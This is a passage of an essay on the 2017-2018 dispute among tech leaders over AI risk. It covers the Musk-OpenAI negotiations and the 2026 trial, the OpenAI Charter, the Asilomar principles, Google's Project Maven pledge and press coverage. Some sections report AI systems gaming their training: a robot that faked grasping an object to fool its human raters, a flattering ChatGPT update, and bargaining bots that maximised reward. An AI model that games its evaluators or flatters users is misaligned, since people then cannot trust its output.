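Three days after that email, Musk asked the American governors for a regulator that could slow every AI team at once. On 21 July he sent his co-founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. Musk was still helping to speed up one of the teams he wanted a regulator to slow, though he could answer a charge of hypocrisy with the argument about competition he had given the governors.

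On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Most of what is known about the talks comes from emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The company chose them to help its case in court, but they date from the time of the talks, and Musk wrote several of them.

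Musk wanted to be chief executive. According to Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, he was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, of whom he would appoint four. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

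Five days later Sutskever and Brockman sent an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but they had seen in the negotiation how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would not give it up. They reminded him that he was afraid Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk create one. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from objecting earlier.

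Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He would give no more money until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

Sutskever and Brockman made a good argument, and it applied to others besides Musk. They argued that a founder's present intentions are a poor safeguard, because nobody can hold him to them once he controls something so valuable. The founders had made the same complaint about Google in 2015, and less than two years later they began making it about each other.

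Musk next proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that OpenAI's greatest asset was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into the control problem. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

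Musk left the board in February. At a farewell meeting, he told the staff that Tesla's AI work would create a conflict of interest, since he might recruit the same engineers. Joshua Achiam, who had recently joined OpenAI, testified in 2026 that Musk also said he wanted to move towards AGI faster than OpenAI was moving. Members of the safety staff questioned Musk about this, and Achiam told him that racing to AGI was unsafe. Musk called him a "jackass". Local News Matters reported from the trial that Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam still worked for OpenAI when he testified and had held shares worth more than $10 million, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But his account fits Musk's emails, in which Musk complained about falling behind Google, not about carelessness.

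### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published a Charter in April 2018, less than two months after Musk's departure. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the new mission as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI also made a promise in the Charter that was unusual for an AI company at the time. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, normally once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions".

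OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that had sound values and was close to AGI would require it to give up the biggest prize in its industry, but the promise had large gaps. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values were sound and how close the rival was to AGI. It promised nothing about a race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous kind. It also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over safety, so it planned to advance its own AI as fast as it could until the promise required it to stop.

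Jack Clark of OpenAI gave Congress a similar account that month. Clark (2018) testified that much of the laboratory's research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities", and he listed safety among its other contributions.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI never invoked its promise to assist a rival. It did discuss merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, but this was during the leadership crisis over Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023, and the companies did not merge.

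Altman published new principles on 26 April 2026, and the promise was not among them. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman (2026) instead wrote in *Our principles* that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader in one way, because it doesn't require a rival to be ahead. But it is a prediction, so OpenAI can't break it as it could a promise. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the old promise still holds.

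The Charter also said that OpenAI expected to publish less because of safety concerns, and for a while the company did. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared misuse, but it released that version in November. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", although he says the company learned from it to release its systems in stages.

### What the court decided, and what it didn't

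Musk sued in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims, AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

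*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. They answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, or even whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise. Musk said he would appeal.

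The judge had also tried to keep the wider argument about AI out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Stuart Russell, an expert witness whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, still told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage over everyone else, and that the resulting winner-take-all struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

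Even without a ruling, the testimony and documents show that Musk and Altman had largely agreed about money. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity, but not one that overshadowed the charity (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, partly support his account. In them, Musk wants the laboratory to become some kind of corporation that is still an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", and says it must "not lose moral high ground".

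Musk and Altman each said that the other could not be trusted with control. Altman described a "hair-raising moment" when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Statements by Altman's former colleagues weakened his side of the story. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) includes both accounts. Brockman, who in 2018 had wanted OpenAI to try to remain a non-profit, revealed that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

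It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a real alternative. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press article, concludes that the cost of computing clearly limited the company's options, but that the role of profit is still disputed. A charity probably could not have raised billions of dollars a year in 2018, but OpenAI needed that much only because it meant to match Google. A laboratory that only studied how to make AI safe could have done a lot with the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised, which was more than ten times Musk's gift to the whole field in 2015. The founders had ruled that out because they thought only a leading laboratory would have any influence.

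### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had called the first Asilomar meeting on long-term risks years earlier, led it at the start with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The partners planned to pay for research, recommend good practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and explain AI to the public. They said they did not intend to lobby governments.

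Apple joined the Partnership on AI in January 2017. The partnership then gave half the seats on its board to people from outside the large companies, including Dario Amodei of OpenAI and a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union. Human Rights Watch, Unicef and Bostrom's institute at Oxford became members that year. Facebook therefore belonged to the same body as some of the people whose warnings Zuckerberg called irresponsible. They did not disagree on most of its subjects, because the partnership worked mainly on harms AI was already causing.

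The partnership's main weakness was that it could not make its members do anything. It had no inspectors or penalties, and a company could help write a recommendation and then ignore it. In April 2019 the partnership published a critical report on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the kind that ProPublica had investigated, and warned courts against relying on such software to keep people in jail. The report was useful, but the founding companies had little to lose from it, because none of them made the best-known program of that type. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that membership changed how the companies behaved.

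### Twenty-three principles

Many of the people who had been arguing in public attended the Asilomar meeting of January 2017, including LeCun and Etzioni as well as Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, wanted the participants to agree on principles for developing AI.

The organisers collected proposals from the many reports that governments, companies and academics had written about AI. They sent a list to the participants before the meeting and revised it after reading the comments. At Asilomar, small groups discussed and rewrote the principles, and then everyone voted. The organisers kept only the twenty-three principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. Five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues.

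The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 include a call for developers to cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". They also call for planning for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. By 2018, more than 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and about 2,500 other people had endorsed the principles. Hawking, Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever signed, and so did LeCun, who had spent an evening in 2014 trying to talk Musk out of his fears. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018.

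The voting rule helps explain how LeCun and Musk could sign the same text. Anything that more than a tenth of the attendees disliked was removed, so the principles contain little that would have obliged anyone to act differently. For example, someone who thinks the expected impact of superintelligence is close to zero can accept the principle on risk and do nothing, while someone who shares Musk's view can read it as a call for urgent work. No principle sets a date, a test or a penalty. Musk endorsed cooperation on safety in January 2017, but by Achiam's account he was leaving OpenAI a year later so that he could go faster.

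The panel on superintelligence consisted of Musk, Bostrom, Russell, Selman, Hassabis, Harris, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher David Chalmers, all of whom thought superintelligence possible. Metz reports that Musk told the room, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Hassabis said that coordination was the problem to work on, because laboratories racing to finish can easily cut back on safety. His own company was in much the same position, since OpenAI had been set up to catch up with it.

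### Learning what people want

DeepMind and OpenAI worked mainly on making AI more capable, but their small safety research groups produced substantive work. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford studied how to build a learning program that would not learn to avoid interruption. Another group, inside Google, studied adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image could cause a neural network to misidentify what it showed. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI would "completely solve" this problem by the end of August, but it was still unsolved years later.

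The most important result came from the two rivals working together. In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down. A person watching OpenAI's boat go in circles could have told at a glance that it wasn't racing, and the new method used that kind of judgement directly:

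1. A program acts in a simulated world, more or less at random at first. The system records short clips of what it does, each lasting one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and chooses the one that looks closer to the desired behaviour. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a score, and the clip's total decides how likely a person is to prefer it.
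4. The program learns by trial and error to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can.
5. Its behaviour changes, which produces new clips. The system sends people the pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree most, and the cycle continues.

If two clips have total scores *A* and *B*, the model's basic estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*). With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73 per cent. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the scores of moments like those in the first and raises the scores of moments like those in the second. After enough comparisons, the model can score behaviour that no person has seen, so the method needs little human time. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did.

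| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing | 700 for each task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each game | Mixed: close to ordinary training or better in some games, well short in others |
| A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | About 900 | Learned with less than an hour of a person's time |

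The backflip was the best demonstration because no game score existed for it. One of the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was less graceful.

The researchers also found ways the method could fail. In one test, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, because the people comparing the clips rewarded it for appearing to succeed. In another, the researchers stopped asking for comparisons early in training, and a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The method needs people to keep judging as the behaviour changes and to be able to see what the system is actually doing. These conditions are easy to meet with a simulated robot but much harder with a system more intelligent than its judges.

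OpenAI applied the method to language a couple of years later. In work published in early 2022, about 40 contractors ranked answers from versions of GPT-3, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable weights, to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Google and Anthropic also used human preferences to train their chatbots.

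This safety research became one of the most valuable commercial techniques in AI. That supports Nadella's and LeCun's confidence in engineers, since the method made systems much better at doing what people asked. It also made them good enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which brought far more money into the race. Chatbots have since shown a problem similar to the grasping robot's. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

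### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google agreed to help the American military with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. After the contract became public in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

The contract was worth $9 million, which Google's parent company earned in about 43 minutes in 2017. But managers expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, according to internal emails that reporters obtained. In early June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

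Pichai published AI principles for Google on 7 June 2018. He listed seven aims, among them that Google's AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be "built and tested for safety". Most important to the protesters, he said Google would not build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that broke international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

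These principles were more specific than anything from Asilomar or the Partnership on AI. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the required security approvals, so it gave up less than it seemed to. The employees' protest changed what Google did, at a time when skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. It did not stop Project Maven, because other companies took over the work.

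The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not do, including the lines on weapons and surveillance. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights but does not rule out weapons. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the change in a joint post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that it never use the laboratory's work for defence, and in 2017 he had signed the founders' letter on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering its three million staff a version of Gemini, the model his laboratory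 had built.

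## Did business interests and the press drive the division?

Google dropped its pledge on weapons when the pledge no longer suited it. If a company's promises can change with its interests, its leaders' opinions about danger might too. People on each side explained the other side's opinions roughly this way. Other critics blamed famous people who talked about AI without understanding it, or journalists who wanted a fight. These explanations help account for the argument's tone, but they explain much less about why people disagreed over the danger.

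### Doubt as a defence against regulation

Tobacco companies learned in the 1950s that they could avoid restrictions without proving cigarettes safe. Governments seldom restrict a profitable product while its danger is in doubt, so the companies only had to persuade officials and the public that scientists had not settled the question. Fossil-fuel companies later used the same method against the science of global warming. In 2018 Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, asked whether technology companies might also cast doubt on the risks of superintelligence. Baum wrote in *October Newsletter* that very profitable industries were driving both global warming and the risk from superintelligence, and that hardly anyone had studied the AI debate as researchers had studied the climate debate.

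Baum distinguished scepticism meant to improve understanding from scepticism that serves some other purpose, though he accepted that one statement could do both. He found hints of the second kind. AI researchers remembered how exaggerated promises had ended in funding cuts, so they had a reason to play down grand predictions. He suspected that Pinker had fitted superintelligence into a story about human progress that he already wanted to tell. Schmidt and Zuckerberg led companies that might lose a lot of money under regulation.

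But Baum thought that much of the existing scepticism was honest. Most of the sceptics he looked at had no apparent ties to industry, and nobody was paying for advertising campaigns. Of 45 projects worldwide trying to build AGI, only two dismissed the risks. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, people sometimes used doubt about superintelligence politically, but far less than they used doubt about climate change.

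He was more worried about what would happen if governments seriously considered regulation. Nobody can test a superintelligence without building one, so the doubt could last until it was too late to act. The people who know most about the technology are also the people who would build it, whereas the agronomists who grew tobacco did not do the research on cancer. Facebook and Google could also influence what the public read on a scale that no cigarette company could.

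The leaders' conduct supports Baum's judgement that the scepticism was mostly honest. Zuckerberg's side argued with Musk over dinner in 2014, with no official or journalist present. Zuckerberg called the danger far-fetched in January 2016, eighteen months before Musk asked the governors for a regulator. If he had only been pretending to be calm to keep regulators away, he probably would not have started so early. Shareholders did not force the opinion on him either, since he controlled most of the votes at Facebook, as Page and Brin did at Alphabet.

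Business interests could still have had a subtler influence. Facebook needed AI to work and needed people to trust it, and someone running such a company may overrate arguments that AI is safe. Outsiders can't measure that effect, and probably neither could Zuckerberg.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics of the warnings argued that the executives who made them might have financial motives. An executive who says that a technology could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors and ambitious engineers. He may also want rules that his own company can afford and its rivals can't. When companies shape rules to serve themselves rather than the public, it is called regulatory capture. For example, if every AI developer had been required to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, many start-ups would have had to close, while Google's parent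 company took in that much in less than an hour in 2017.

Baum also allowed for this possibility, comparing it to "greenwashing", in which a company advertises its concern for the environment so that governments will not regulate it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, has made the related argument that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives.

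Google, Facebook and Microsoft had the most to gain in 2017 from rules that only a giant could afford to follow, but their lobby group asked governments to be cautious about any new rules. The charge of regulatory capture, which became common in 2023, therefore fits 2017 badly. Musk was the one who wanted a regulatory agency, and his laboratory had about 55 staff and was losing to Google. A regulator that slowed every team would have helped whichever team was behind, so Musk had a challenger's interest in regulation. This doesn't reveal his motive, because he would have asked for the same thing if he sincerely feared what Google might build.

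Musk's conduct gives more support to the idea that warnings work as advertising. In November 2017 The Independent reported that he had shown a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and told them there was "maybe" a 5 to 10 per cent chance of making AI safe. On 7 December he spoke at a Tesla event in California during NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms that Tesla is working on its own new AI* described the evening as "seemingly a recruiting effort". Andrej Karpathy, whom Tesla had hired from OpenAI that summer, sat beside him.

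Musk told the researchers that Tesla was designing AI chips that would be the best in the world. He also promised fully autonomous driving within two years, and driving ten times better than a person's within three, according to a guest's account in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Is Developing Artificial Intelligence* (Huddleston, 2017). Both forecasts were wrong. At the same event he said he expected AGI in seven or eight years, according to an account on Slashdot.

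Musk's fear of superintelligence did not necessarily conflict with hiring people to write software for cars. But eight weeks later he proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, a laboratory whose purpose was to build AGI. He was evidently willing to have one company develop both harmless AI and the kind he feared, provided that he controlled it. A young researcher choosing an employer may also find a prediction of AGI within eight years more attractive than alarming.

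Musk's estimates of the danger also changed in a direction that suited his business interests. By October 2024 he was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI, and he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). Taken literally, his estimate of the chance of failure had fallen from at least 90 per cent to at most 20. The two remarks may not be about quite the same thing, and he had seen seven years of progress in between. Still, he gave the higher estimate to employees of a company that he presented as a remedy, and the lower one while seeking investment in xAI.

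If interests drove the division, one should be able to guess a person's opinion from their business. That works for Zuckerberg but not for many others:

| Person | Business interest in 2017 | What it would favour | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook relied on AI and faced criticism over false news | Playing down the danger | Played it down |
| Demis Hassabis | Google owned his laboratory | Playing down the danger | Took it seriously, and kept building |
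| Elon Musk | Tesla sold cars that used AI; OpenAI trailed Google | Reassuring customers but slowing rivals | Warned everybody and asked for a regulator |
| Rodney Brooks | He had founded two robot companies | Exaggerating what robots could do | Said that robots would spread slowly |
| Kate Crawford | She worked for Microsoft | Silence about the harm AI was doing | Publicised it |

Hassabis and LeCun are the most useful pair for testing whether business interests drove the division, because they had almost the same job. Each ran an AI laboratory for a company that earned most of its revenue from advertising, yet they disagreed about whether anyone needed to prepare for superintelligence. Business interests explain what companies asked governments for much better than they explain their leaders' opinions. Alphabet's leaders held widely different opinions about AI, but Google's lobbyists still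 asked for caution about new laws.

### Famous people and AI experts

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, blamed prestige more than money. Hawking was a great physicist and Musk a successful entrepreneur, but neither had studied AI. Galanos called such people "expanding experts" because they used the authority they had earned in one field to speak about another, where their knowledge was questionable. Drawing on academic work about expertise, Galanos compiled a chronology of warnings that prestigious people gave in the press between 2014 and 2018, then looked for traces of them in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concluded that the warnings had influenced these documents while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that governments include AI experts in policymaking.

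Galanos was right about who got the attention. The governors invited Musk, and Hickenlooper said the room stopped talking for him. Russell did not command that kind of attention. But the claim that experts were absent is too strong. Russell, Amodei and Horvitz were AI researchers who had taken up the subject by 2016, and surveys found that a substantial minority of their colleagues took Russell's argument seriously.

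A warning can also appear in a policy document without changing the policy. Even if the celebrities had captured officials' attention, they gained little from it. The Obama White House discussed superintelligence but set it aside, and the House of Lords committee advised against AI-specific regulation.

The charge of misplaced authority also applies to people Galanos's title doesn't cover. Pinker is a psychologist. Zuckerberg employed distinguished AI researchers but was not one himself, and his opinion received worldwide attention for the same reason that Musk's did. If everyone without a record in AI research had kept quiet, Russell, Selman, Amodei and Hassabis would still have been arguing with LeCun, Ng, Etzioni and Brooks, but far fewer people would have heard them and the argument would probably have been more polite.

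### What British newspapers printed

The press influenced which of these people the public heard from. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months in 2018. Nearly 60 per cent were about industry announcements, initiatives and products, including smartphones, running shoes and sex robots, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on people in government.

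Journalists often presented AI as the answer to a public problem, such as cancer, and rarely asked whether something else would work better. Brennen pointed out that news organisations had cut specialist science and technology reporters, and a reporter without time or training can write up a company's announcement more easily than a dispute about reward functions. Right-leaning outlets paid more attention to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones paid more attention to discrimination and privacy.

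Most of the coverage suited companies and gave Zuckerberg little to object to, which doesn't fit the common complaint that the press frightened people about AI. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles (about 90), but that count includes any article that mentioned him, even stories about Tesla, so it doesn't show how often readers met his warnings. The study also covers only Britain, while most of the leaders in the dispute were American.

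When journalists did report the warnings, they tended to sharpen them. Musk's remark to the Neuralink staff was a guess that began with "maybe", but The Next Web's headline, *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017), presented it as a confirmation, as if he had inside knowledge. In July 2017 AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* described the two men as "trading jabs". This was accurate enough, but a reader could easily have concluded that there were only two opinions about AI, Musk's and Zuckerberg's.

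The press did not create the disagreement. Musk and Zuckerberg had disagreed since their dinner in 2014, which no newspaper reported for more than three years.

### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down in fear

A few days after Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding limited, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language.

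In the real experiment, Facebook's researchers built programs that negotiated over how to share a few objects, such as books and balls, by typing messages to each other. The objects were worth different numbers of points to each program, so they had to bargain to get a good deal. The programs first learned from conversations between people, then practised against each other and earned points for favourable deals. They earned nothing for writing proper English, and their English got worse. A program would write something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three objects and leave the rest, as Fortune (2026) explained. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, and a private language was useless for that, so they changed the settings and carried on.

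Facebook's researchers had published the work in June without causing alarm, but the story spread widely on Monday 31 July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), which corrected the story the next day, reported that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News had announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg helped to make it news. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* opened with Musk's insult, then said that Facebook had acted because "things got out of hand". Readers would naturally have concluded that events had proved Musk right within a week.

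Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, replied on the site that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". He said that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI, and that researchers had been publishing work on invented languages for decades. Facebook, which had one of the largest audiences in the world, had still made no statement a week later, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017).

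Batra also explained the chatbots' behavior, writing that programs trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways" to get the most reward, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. OpenAI's boat had done much the same when it collected points and ignored the race. The chatbots were therefore a small, harmless example of the problem that worried Russell and Amodei, but the newspapers missed it because they were looking for a story about machines rebelling. The false version probably did the serious warnings more harm than good, since anyone who learned the truth had a reason to disbelieve the next warning. Batra told Fortune that he saw the same pattern in the reaction to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that caused a stir early in 2026.

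### What the public thought

Most Americans supported regulating AI before Musk asked the governors for it. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 people published in April 2017, 71 per cent supported national regulation and 67 per cent supported international regulation, according to *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017). Many respondents admitted knowing little about the subject.

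In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted a more careful survey of 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They asked what long-run effect people would expect on humanity if machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The centre's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34 per cent expected harm, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", which the question linked to possible human extinction. Twenty-six per cent expected good results, and 18 per cent didn't know.

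The public expected such machines much sooner than AI researchers did. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the method that Grace's team had used for the researchers, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, while the researchers had given the same chance by 2061. The researchers had a stricter definition, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained so large a gap. The public's date looks less naive now than it did in 2018.

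The survey also bears on Crawford's suggestion that superintelligence mainly worried affluent men. Thirty-nine per cent of men supported building such machines, compared with 25 per cent of women. Support was 47 per cent among people with family incomes above $100,000 and 24 per cent among those below $30,000. Support was therefore stronger among people who resembled the technology leaders, but this doesn't prove that women and poorer people shared Musk's fear of extinction, because they could have opposed the technology over jobs.

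Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg had persuaded the American public. In a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, 82 per cent of respondents wanted AI and robots carefully managed, which is closer to Musk's position. Yet when Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, it made no difference to their views on military AI or cooperation with China. Zuckerberg's company, Facebook, was the organisation Americans trusted least to develop AI in the public interest. The survey took place two months after he appeared before the Senate over Cambridge Analytica, which probably damaged trust in the company. University researchers were trusted most, with half the public expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

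By the autumn of 2025, three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, according to a survey of 2,000 people in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). They preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry self-regulation, and most did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its questions may have encouraged these answers. Even so, the result is close to the 71 per cent that Morning Consult found eight years earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

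## How did the division carry into later debates?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies, including Musk, said within nine hours of one another that AI development should slow down. Most Americans had by then wanted AI regulated for nearly a decade. Three days later Zuckerberg said that no coordinated slowdown was needed. The disagreement partly continued his 2017 quarrel with Musk, because the same people and a few of the same institutions had been arguing in the meantime. But by 2026 Zuckerberg was using an argument that Musk and Altman had once used to justify founding OpenAI, and Musk no longer seemed to want the regulator he had asked for.

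### Anthropic and the letters of 2023

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 after disagreements about its direction. He and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay about the company. They reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not careful people built it, so careful people had to be among those building the most capable systems. They also expected a company that competed on safety to push its rivals to become safer, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

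The argument for being at the frontier came from OpenAI, whose leaders had put it in their Charter in 2018. Amodei was working there at the time, so this was influence and not just resemblance. As before, the argument led people who feared a race to add a competitor to it. Musk and Altman had started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, and Amodei started Anthropic because he disagreed with OpenAI's leaders. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, and by February 2026 it was valued at $380 billion.

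In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had once funded, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Russell and Musk both signed. No laboratory paused. Musk was already setting up his own, X.AI, which he had registered in Nevada on 9 March and would announce in July.

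Musk co-signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, as Grech (2026) correctly recalls in *Dario Is Right*. His signature contradicts Berkowitz (2026), who wrote in the Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown. An outside institute's letter was arguably not an industry-wide call, but readers would still have got the impression that Musk had changed his mind. He asked for a pause in 2023, then built an AI company, and backed a slowdown in 2026.

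In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a single-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Gates signed it. In 2018 Etzioni had described the people on Musk's side as philosophers, social scientists and writers, but by 2023 they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

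They also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. He told Metz, the reporter who had revealed the Palo Alto dinner, that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. LeCun, who had once worked in Hinton's group, called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He thought that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would try another approach.

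Hinton's new position resembled Musk's, but there is little sign that Musk influenced him. Hinton said the progress of language models had changed his mind. LeCun had seen the same progress but disagreed with him about where it would lead, much as researchers had disagreed about AlphaGo.

### The Senate forum and the Californian bill

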